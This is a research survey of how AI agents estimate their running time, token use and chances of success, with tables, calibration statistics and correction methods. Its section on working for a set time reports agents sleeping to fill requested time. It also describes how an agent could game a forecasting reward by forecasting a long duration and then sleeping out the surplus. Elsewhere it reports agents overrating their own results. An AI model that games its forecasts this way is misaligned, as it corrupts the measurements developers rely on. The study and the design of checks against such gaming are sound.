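Agents were much better at judging how long a finished run had taken, if they could see clues about the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks and asked how long they had taken, under five conditions. The answers were almost exact when the agent had a tool that reported elapsed time, and still close when it had only its own session to go on or read a reconstructed transcript.

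Such transcripts contain many clues about timing, such as test output showing a 2.34-second run, file creation times and log timestamps. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from the science questions. Without those questions, the typical misses were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The edited transcripts also lacked the model's encrypted reasoning, so the missing timing clues may not explain the whole increase.

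This explains most of the contrast with Garikaparthi's models, which had no timestamps and recalled durations poorly. Agents seem to work out elapsed time from evidence, and crude evidence can be enough. In an earlier set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' own reports.

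### Working for a set time

Predicting how long a task will take turned out to be a different skill from working for a requested time. In their largest experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. They requested a short, a medium and a long duration for each task, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

When asked to work for a set time, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of that time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 when it forecast its running time. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable only 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. The differences between the models remained when the researchers swapped their harnesses.

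An agent can keep to a time limit only if it checks the clock. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes.

Astra often filled the requested time by re-checking its work or waiting. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, all on tasks that required tools. In 11 of them, Astra was still doing useful work near the end. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs. Re-checking can be useful, but for nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

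Astra slept because the user had asked for a full period of work. Agents could also use sleep to exploit a developer's reward for accurate time forecasts. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcome, as when a meteorologist forecasts rain. But an agent can forecast 30 minutes, finish in 10 and sleep for 20, which makes its forecast perfect. A test of forecasting therefore needs a separate run, as in the main experiment, or a check of what the agent did with the time.

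### The same task, run again

Even an agent that knew its speed and its tools could not predict exactly how long a run would take, because it may approach the task differently each time. When Zheng and colleagues ran one software task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions.

Bai and colleagues have far more data, though they counted tokens rather than minutes. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 software issues. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Typically, the longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as the shortest. The runs that used more tokens often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The variation was also largest on the tasks that used the most tokens, so those tasks are the hardest to forecast.

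Variation between runs limits how accurate a single forecast can be. If two runs of a task differ by a factor of 30, any forecast will be off by a factor of at least √30, or about 5.5, for one of them. If they differ by a factor of two, a forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale will be off by a factor of only about 1.4 for each. For the task that took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a forecast of 259 would have been off by a factor of 1.55 at worst. The agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, so variation between runs probably explains only a small part of their error. This comparison is rough because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task only once without a time request, so they could not measure the variation in their own data.

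Agents could allow for this variation by giving a range, but the ranges they give are too narrow. In *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), agents gave a range before each run that was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the total number of tokens used. Only 52.7% of the ranges contained the true total.

### Too much time, too few tokens

Agents mostly overestimate how long they will take, yet they underestimate how many tokens they will use. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, all eight models forecast too few tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in estimates of what a run still needed, across five models and four environments.

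| Study | What the agent estimated | When | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | Seconds for the whole task | Before starting, from the description | Too high for GPT-5 and GPT-4o |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes for the whole task | Before starting, from the description | Too high |
| Bai and colleagues | Input and output tokens for the whole task | Before starting, after inspecting the code | Too low, most of all for input |
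| Lin and colleagues | Remaining tokens (money, weeks and storage space in a simulated warehouse) | After each step, with the usage so far | Too low |

Part of the answer is that tokens and minutes measure different things. An agent calls its model many times, and each call sends the whole conversation again. If each of 20 calls adds 5,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens in total. An agent that counts only the files it will read and the code it will write would underestimate this total by a factor of about ten. Ouyang and colleagues base their forecasting method on this effect. If a stage of the work adds *g* tokens to the conversation and *n* calls follow, the stage adds *n* × *g* tokens to the total.

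The repeated text adds little time, because providers store their processing of the earlier conversation. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) traces a coding agent call by call and finds that reading time followed the amount of new text, while writing time followed the length of the output. A run can therefore use a million tokens and still be quick, and a low token forecast doesn't necessarily imply a low time forecast.

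But repeated text can't be the whole explanation. The agents in the study by Bai and colleagues also underestimated their output tokens, which the model generates only once and which do take time. Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each step and still found the estimates too low.

The researchers also asked for estimates at different points, but this doesn't explain the conflict well. Lin and colleagues found that estimates made before the first step were usually too low as well. Bai and colleagues let their agents inspect the code first, but on ProgramBench, letting agents inspect the task did not shorten their time forecasts. The models and tasks also differed, which could matter. GPT-4o's time estimates were too long for its quick runs and mostly too short for runs that got stuck.

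Agents may instead underestimate both how much they will write and how fast they write. An agent that expects to write half as much as it will, at a sixth of its real speed, will predict three times the correct duration. Or agents may not calculate minutes from tokens. They could base their time estimates on text about human work, which is plentiful, and their token estimates on the length of ordinary documents, because people have written much less about how many tokens agents use.

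None of the four studies had the same agent forecast both minutes and tokens for the same runs, so these explanations remain untested. A simple way to check one of them would be to tell agents their generation speed. If they overestimate running time because they underestimate that speed, their forecasts should get shorter. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list this experiment as future work.

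## How accurately do agents predict whether they will succeed?

Agents usually overstate their odds of success. On hard tasks they often do so by more than 30 percentage points, and the odds they state are only slightly higher for runs that succeed than for runs that fail. Some models released since mid-2026 are much more accurate on easier tasks, but one of them still overestimated its odds by 51 percentage points on open math problems.

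### From questions to tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. In one test, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to the word "True" as its confidence. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), these probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models on many single-question tasks.

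Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents, replacing "the probability that I know" with "the probability that I succeed". A model's training mostly determines whether it can name the capital of France, but whether an agent fixes a bug also depends on what it finds in the files, which approach it tries first and whether it notices a failed test.

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran agents 32 times on each of 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models for these tasks, succeeded in 73% of its runs but solved 92% of the tasks at least once. If success depended only on the task, those two figures would be equal. On tasks that an agent solves only some of the time, even the best possible forecast made beforehand couldn't identify which runs would succeed, so its AUROC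 would be below 1.

### Forecasts for 100 bug fixes

Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that require changes to about four files on average. For each agent, a second agent built on the same model then estimated the odds that the first would succeed, so the experiment measured how well a model judges another copy of itself.

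The second agent estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, it could read the project's files and their history but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix, either with a standard prompt or with instructions to search for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
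|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Before and after the work, the agents overestimated their chances of success so much that all their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% for every task. Their best score was 0.26, from Claude when told to find bugs, and their worst was 0.77, from Gemini before the work.

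The odds also separated successes from failures poorly. The next table gives the AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, told to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

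Most of these intervals include 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. They are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 of the tasks. The sample is still large enough to show overconfidence, because the uncertainty in the true success rate is about 10 points and the gaps are 34 to 77 points.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. If there were no real difference, three independent models would all show this pattern one time in eight, so it could easily be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy fix, it estimated 82%, but the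 fix failed.

The researchers also used 25 tasks to check whether models favour their own work. On average, GPT gave its own fixes a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own fixes 72% and GPT's 91%. Some of this difference may be deserved, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini did. All four averages were too high, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

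### Doubt that doesn't help

The agents' estimated odds of success fell between the first and last checks on 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. On average, they fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so a drop was not a useful sign that a run was going wrong. Claude's odds fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). A warning triggered by falling odds would have gone off on nearly every Claude run.

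Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the last. Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed close to 0.5. GPT's calibration gap did shrink from 32 points to 12, but only because its odds fell by about as much on successes as on failures.

One possible reason is that a half-finished fix looks unfinished whether or not the run will succeed. That would also explain why Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell to 17%, below its true success rate, and then returned to 61% once there was a complete fix to review.

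### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs sometimes helped it find a real flaw. One task was to make a library catalogue return an extra book identifier, and the attempted fix failed. With the standard instructions, the agent judged the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. When told to search for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

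Across all tasks, the instruction lowered the estimated odds of success, which improves calibration when the estimates are too high. It also improves discrimination if the estimates fall more for bad fixes than for good ones. Suppose a standard review gives a good fix an 80% chance of success and a bad one 70%. If the new instruction lowers both by 12 points, the estimates are closer to the actual success rate, but they don't separate the two fixes any better than before.

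This is roughly what happened with GPT, whose odds fell by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones. The statistical rescaling described earlier corrects such a shift more precisely and without a second review. For Gemini, the odds fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and for Claude by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failures may mean the instruction gave the two models some real information, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-finding review also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per fix compared with $0.23.

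### When failure costs money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on their estimated chances of success. They first asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

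In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row for similar tasks. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. The model gave its odds of success with each decision, and was told the result after each contract it accepted. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve.

For a model that only wants to maximize its average profit, accepting a contract with success odds *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars. It should therefore accept whenever its odds are above 50%. If it accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *b* of those it cannot, its average profit per contract is

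½*a* − ½*b*.

A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract, while a model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, even if its probability estimates rank the tasks perfectly. For example, a model that gives itself a 90% chance on every task it can solve and a 70% chance on every task it can't will still accept them all.

In this game, a model could earn more just by becoming more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate had fallen to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a greater than 50% chance of success on average, despite the earlier failures.

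Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally, given their inflated estimates of success. For each model and each level of earnings so far, they looked for the estimated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fitted these cutoffs. The cutoffs were above 50%, which means the models were risk-averse.

The researchers also checked that the choices were consistent with wanting more money, but this check could not have failed. At the cutoff *p*, a model with *w* dollars values accepting and declining equally. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars, then

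*p*[*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*)[*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)].

The two differences always have the same sign, so once the researchers set the first dollar's value to be positive, every other dollar's value is positive too, whatever the cutoffs are. The evidence better supports a narrower finding, that the models' decisions followed their stated odds of success. This may partly reflect the format, since each model wrote its odds immediately before its decision. Still, an agent that follows its stated odds but overestimates them will take on tasks that it should decline or hand to a person.

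### Odds from the agent doing the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work through 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, which is similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier. This time the working agent itself estimated its chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment became less confident. The working agents may have been more committed to their approach than an outside reviewer would be, because they had chosen it and could see their earlier forecasts. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

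The Sonnet models quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, and their AUROC rose at first. Then their confidence slowly increased on the tasks they were failing too, and their AUROC fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked. For four of the ten models, the odds stated after submitting the fix separated them significantly better than the first odds did. Kaddour and colleagues found a hint that forecasts are better before the work, but this study's evidence is stronger because it used five times as many tasks, and it suggests that any such advantage isn't general. The models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

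### What the number reflects

When an agent states 80% confidence in a result, the number may partly reflect how willing it is to give that result to the user, not just how likely the result is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and could either give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

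That gap could arise even if stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, provided the model gives its answer whenever its confidence exceeds some cutoff. Kumaran therefore compared stated confidence with the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options as it chooses one. In the four models tested without reasoning, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Kumaran then statistically removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with this measure. The remainder still predicted whether the model gave its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted whether the answer was correct (0.49).

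Internal activity in Gemma 4, an open model from Google, also predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the prompt offering the choice, the AUROC was 0.94 for the choice and 0.66 for correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

If the same holds for agents, it is unsurprising that they give high odds of success after a run, because an agent usually stops when it is ready to submit its work. However, Kumaran tested question answering rather than long tasks.

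Confidence can also depend on how a model expresses it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on short puzzles about hidden objects. In some, the clues left two boxes possible, so the right reply was that the object "might" be in one of them. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

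The researchers traced this to the model's default towards certainty, which a small group of internal features overrides when the clues are incomplete. Strengthening those features corrected 32 of 34 wrong answers in words but only 1 of 241 wrong scores. The comparison is somewhat biased against numerical scores, because only a 5 counted as certain, and the model might have given a 5 because it was sure that the clues were incomplete. The researchers also tested only one small model, with reasoning switched off, so frontier agents may not have the same problem.

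Another possibility is that models judge the task, or AI systems in general, rather than themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had frontier models predict their own behaviour on four sets of test questions. The predictions were about as accurate for smaller models as for the models that made them. Suvarna and colleagues report a seemingly similar case. On one login-system task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, however, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and solved it once, so their forecasts did sometimes reflect their own limits.

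A model's general knowledge of AI can't explain all of its overconfidence, because most of what it has read about AI describes older and usually weaker systems. If anything, that should make its forecasts too low.

Models' internal activity may also contain better information about their chances of success than their stated predictions do. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted the success of small agents more accurately from their internal activity than from their visible output. Training on final outcomes can also make the stated odds more accurate, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found for a small agent in simulated environments.

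### Models released since mid-2026

Users can't easily look up how well calibrated a new model is. GPT-4's technical report was the last for a major model to include calibration curves, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). Independent researchers have published some of the missing data.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents on financial questions that they had to answer by searching a folder of documents. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved conjectures in geometry. The table also includes GLM-5.2's results on two sets of command-line tasks.

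| Work | Model | When it gave the odds | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Before | 62% | 10% |
| Command line, harder set | GLM-5.2 | Before | 77% | 62% |
| Command line, easier set | GLM-5.2 | Before | 86% | 73% |
| Documents, with irrelevant files | GPT-5.6 Sol | After | 98% | 79% |
| Documents, with irrelevant files | Fable 5 | After | 88% | 81% |
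| Documents, relevant files only | GPT-5.6 Sol | After | 99% | 83% |
| Documents, relevant files only | Fable 5 | After | 92% | 89% |

Actual success ranges from 10% to 89%, but the stated odds range only from 62% to 99%. These figures come from different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. However, Suvarna and colleagues also found that each of the three models they tested gave lower odds on the harder set of tasks, but lowered them by less than its success rate fell. The two small models overestimated their odds of success by 22 to 41 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for GLM-5.2.

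The gap between an agent's predicted and actual success rates can shrink without the agent getting better at predicting whether it will succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 10 percentage points on average. As models improve, their overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks will tend to shrink even if their predictions stay the same.

The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain this way, because their success rates were similar. When Sol had only the relevant files, it gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 answers, so its confidence was little help in finding the 21 that the grader marked wrong. However, Sánchez used only 41 questions. The automatic grader also sometimes rejected correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", so Sol's true gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

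Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program and then estimate their score out of 100 on hidden tests, rather than their odds of success. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, but its average score was 96.8%, so it had little room to overrate itself. It was still overconfident when it failed badly. On one rebuild of the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

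Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but newer models are not overconfident on every kind of work. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on a single-step task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. Most models the same researchers had tested a month earlier were overconfident. None of these studies covers success forecasts by GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, two of the agents in the main running-time experiments.

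On very hard tasks, agents still overestimate their chances of success. In August 2026, Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. Khaitan and colleagues excluded those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks, with web search and several copies running in parallel. It settled 9, with computer-checked proofs, whereas its estimates implied about 54. Part of the gap comes from letting the model choose the problems, because picking those with the highest estimates tends to select ones it has overestimated.

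The odds were more useful for ranking the conjectures. Their AUROC was 0.71, higher than any in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. But there were only nine successes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the result is even less certain because several of the solved problems were closely related. Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 problems, but from the stated odds she would have expected at least 12 solutions instead of 4.

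## Where can a better estimate come from than the agent's own guess?

A harness that keeps records of finished runs can usually improve on the agent's own estimates. The agent's guesses give some indication of which tasks will be long or hard, but they are often much too high or too low overall, and the harness can use its records to correct them. Without records, benchmark results can provide rough odds of success. Developers who control the model can also train it to state better odds.

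| Source | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past runs | Running times and graded results of similar tasks | Treats every task in the class alike, and goes out of date |
| A benchmark curve | The model's benchmark results and a guess at how long a person would need | Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real ones |
| Correcting the agent's estimates | The agent's past estimates with the outcomes | Can't separate successes from failures better than the agent did |
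| Training on outcomes | Access to the model's weights and many graded attempts | Evidence only from small models in simulated environments |

### Records of past runs

A busy harness can collect hundreds of comparable runs in a week and log their running times automatically, whereas planners of tram lines have to search for a handful of comparable projects. Graded results are harder to collect because, as *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out, each one takes model calls, tool use and often a person's judgment. Whether the tests passed or the user accepted the work is easier to record, though users sometimes accept a flawed fix.

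The harness then has to choose the reference class. Suppose it has logged 5 bug fixes in the programmer's current project and 500 bug fixes elsewhere. The 5 are more similar to the next task, but they are too few to trust. A standard compromise is to combine them:

estimated odds = (successes in the narrow class + *m* × success rate in the broad class) / (runs in the narrow class + *m*).

Here *m* is the number of runs the broad rate counts as. With 5 successes in 5 local fixes, a broad rate of 80% and an *m* of 10, the estimate is (5 + 8)/15, or 87%, instead of 100%. A developer can choose *m* by checking which value would have best predicted earlier runs.

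The number of runs needed depends on what the harness is estimating. If the true success rate is 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points after 20 runs, 8 after 100 and 4 after 400. To tell the user the longest a task is likely to take, the harness could give the duration of the longest run so far. It needs 29 runs for 95% confidence that this duration is at least the true 90th percentile, because the chance that all 29 fall below that percentile is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

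These figures assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task are strongly dependent, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), so they carry redundant information. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, 20 runs spread over 4 tasks provide no more information than one run of each task would. Logs can also understate long waits when users stop runs early. If a user stops a run after 30 minutes, the harness should record "longer than 30 minutes", not "30 minutes".

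Past records don't always give a better estimate than the agent does. Ouyang and colleagues compared two forecasts of token use, with six models and four sets of tasks. One was the median of past runs on the same set, and the other was the agent's own estimate after inspecting its workspace. The agent's average error was 12% to 30% smaller in all 24 combinations of model and task set. The median is the same for every task in a set, while the agent could see which tasks looked large.

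For forecasts in minutes, the result could easily be the opposite. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes for runs that took an average of 17.5 minutes, so even a crude record of earlier runs would have been much closer. Records help most when the agent consistently guesses too high or too low, while the agent's own guess helps most when tasks vary a lot in size.

A statistical model can use both past runs and the wording of the new task. TokenCast, the forecasting system that Ouyang and colleagues built, does this without asking the agent for an estimate. Before a run started, it beat the agent's own token estimate in only 11 of the 24 combinations tested.

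### When the model, harness or server changes

A faster server changes only part of the running time. In the runs timed by Zheng and colleagues, the model's generation took 40–45% of the wait. If a provider doubles the generation speed, a 10-minute run with 4.2 minutes of generation will take about 7.9 minutes. A harness can make this adjustment if it logs the parts separately:

running time ≈ start-up time + output tokens / generation speed + tool time.

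A new model version is harder to adjust for because it may take different steps and succeed at different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues add that even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour, and they recommend repeating reliability tests after updates.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how well old records transfer, again for tokens. When they tested TokenCast on a kind of task missing from its records, its error in forecasting the rest of a run was 47% larger than that of the agent's own estimates. After they added 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's. Forecasts were also less accurate after a move to a new harness. Those based on the old harness's runs were 4% worse than quoting the new harness's median, while those based on the new harness's runs were 17% better.

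Switching off GPT-5.4's reasoning affected predictions less. The typical run fell from 273,000 tokens to 238,000, but the old records still predicted the rest of a run as well as records from the new setting did. So instead of deleting its log after every update, a harness can give old runs less weight until it has collected a few dozen new ones, and check whether the old runs still predict what happens.

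### Odds from METR's time-horizon curve

A user with no records can start from benchmark results. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually several attempts at each. It then fits a curve that relates the odds of success to how long a human expert needs for the task. The published formula is

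*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the human expert's time, *h* is the model's time horizon, meaning the human time at which its odds are 50%, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Since −β(log *h* − log *t*) equals β log(*t*/*h*), and e raised to that power is (*t*/*h*)^β, the formula simplifies to

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

If a model has a horizon *h* of 120 minutes and β = 0.8, its chance of completing a task that would take an expert *t* = 30 minutes is about 75%. Here *t*/*h* is 0.25, 0.25^0.8 is about 0.33, and 1/(1 + 0.33) is about 0.75.

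| Time a human expert would need | Odds of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

The 30 minutes in this example is how long the task would take a person, not the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and omits exact agent times because these vary so much with the provider and the setup. If the agent would need 6 minutes and a user entered 6 instead of 30, the formula would wrongly give a 92% chance of success.

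The user has to guess *t*, and even researchers find this hard. METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If the 30-minute task could be a 7.5-minute or a 2-hour task, the agent's chance of success could be anywhere from 90% to 50%. METR's experts came to each task with little background, so a programmer should estimate how long the task would take a capable newcomer, not someone who knows the code.

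The curve is also uncertain. METR's confidence intervals for the horizon often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, which would put the odds in the example between 64% and 84%. The formula also predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. The horizon for 80% odds almost doubled, to over 2 hours. So a few failures on easy tasks can noticeably change the formula's odds for long ones.

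A larger problem is that real tasks differ from the benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and programs can grade them. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. So 75% is probably too high for the programmer's bug. In May 2026 METR also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which limits the method's use for the strongest models.

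An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An estimate near 50% therefore matched the group's average but was far off for most of the individual tasks.

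Other researchers replace human time with a more general measure of difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses *p* = σ(θ − *d*), where θ is the agent's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. METR's formula is a version of this in which difficulty depends only on human time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts a new coding task's difficulty from its features, including ratings by another language model, and combines this with the agent's known ability, so the user would not have to guess *t*. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates human time from how often models solve a task. This is useful for benchmarks that nobody has timed, but a user's new task has no such record.

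### Correcting the agent's stated odds

If a harness has saved an agent's stated odds along with the results, it can learn how to translate them. The usual method is Platt scaling, which *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes as a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. One common version works like this:

1. Collect finished runs, each with the stated odds *s* and the result.
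2. Convert the odds to log-odds, *L* = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Stated odds of 0% or 100% have to be capped first, for example at 1% and 99%.
3. Find the numbers *a* and *b* that make the recorded results most likely under *p* = σ(*a* + *bL*).
4. Use the formula on new runs, and check its calibration on runs that weren't used to fit it.

Suppose an overconfident agent's record gives *a* = −1.12 and *b* = 0.5. A stated 90% chance of success becomes 50%, 73% becomes 35%, and 50% becomes 25%. The negative *a* lowers all the estimates. A *b* below 1 moves them closer together, which is appropriate when actual success rates differ less than the stated chances do.

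As long as *b* is positive, the correction repairs calibration without changing the order of the runs, so the AUROC stays the same. If the stated odds contain no information, the best *b* is zero and every task gets the average success rate as its estimate.

Better separating tasks likely to succeed from those likely to fail requires more information. *Fine-grained Approaches* fits separate corrections for clusters of similar cases. If an agent gives every task an 80% chance of success but succeeds on 90% of documentation changes and 40% of database changes, a single correction can't distinguish the two types. Each cluster needs its own graded runs, including failures. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails only about five times in 100 runs, which is very little data for fitting a correction.

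*Agentic Confidence Calibration* instead estimates success from the whole run, using signals such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. This can make the estimates better at separating successful runs from failed ones, but most of these signals don't exist until the agent has started work.

### Turning a time estimate into a range

Records of past forecasts can also supply a range. The method, called conformal prediction, doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. A harness with 19 finished runs could use it to get a 90% range:

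1. For each run, divide the larger of the forecast and the actual time by the smaller. A forecast of 15 minutes for a 5-minute run gives 3.
2. Sort the 19 factors and take the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18.
3. Divide and multiply the new forecast by this factor to get the two ends of the range.

This works because, if the new run is like the old ones, its factor is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among theirs. The actual time falls inside the range for 18 of those positions, or 90%. A 90% range needs at least 9 past runs, because with fewer the method would require a factor larger than any recorded.

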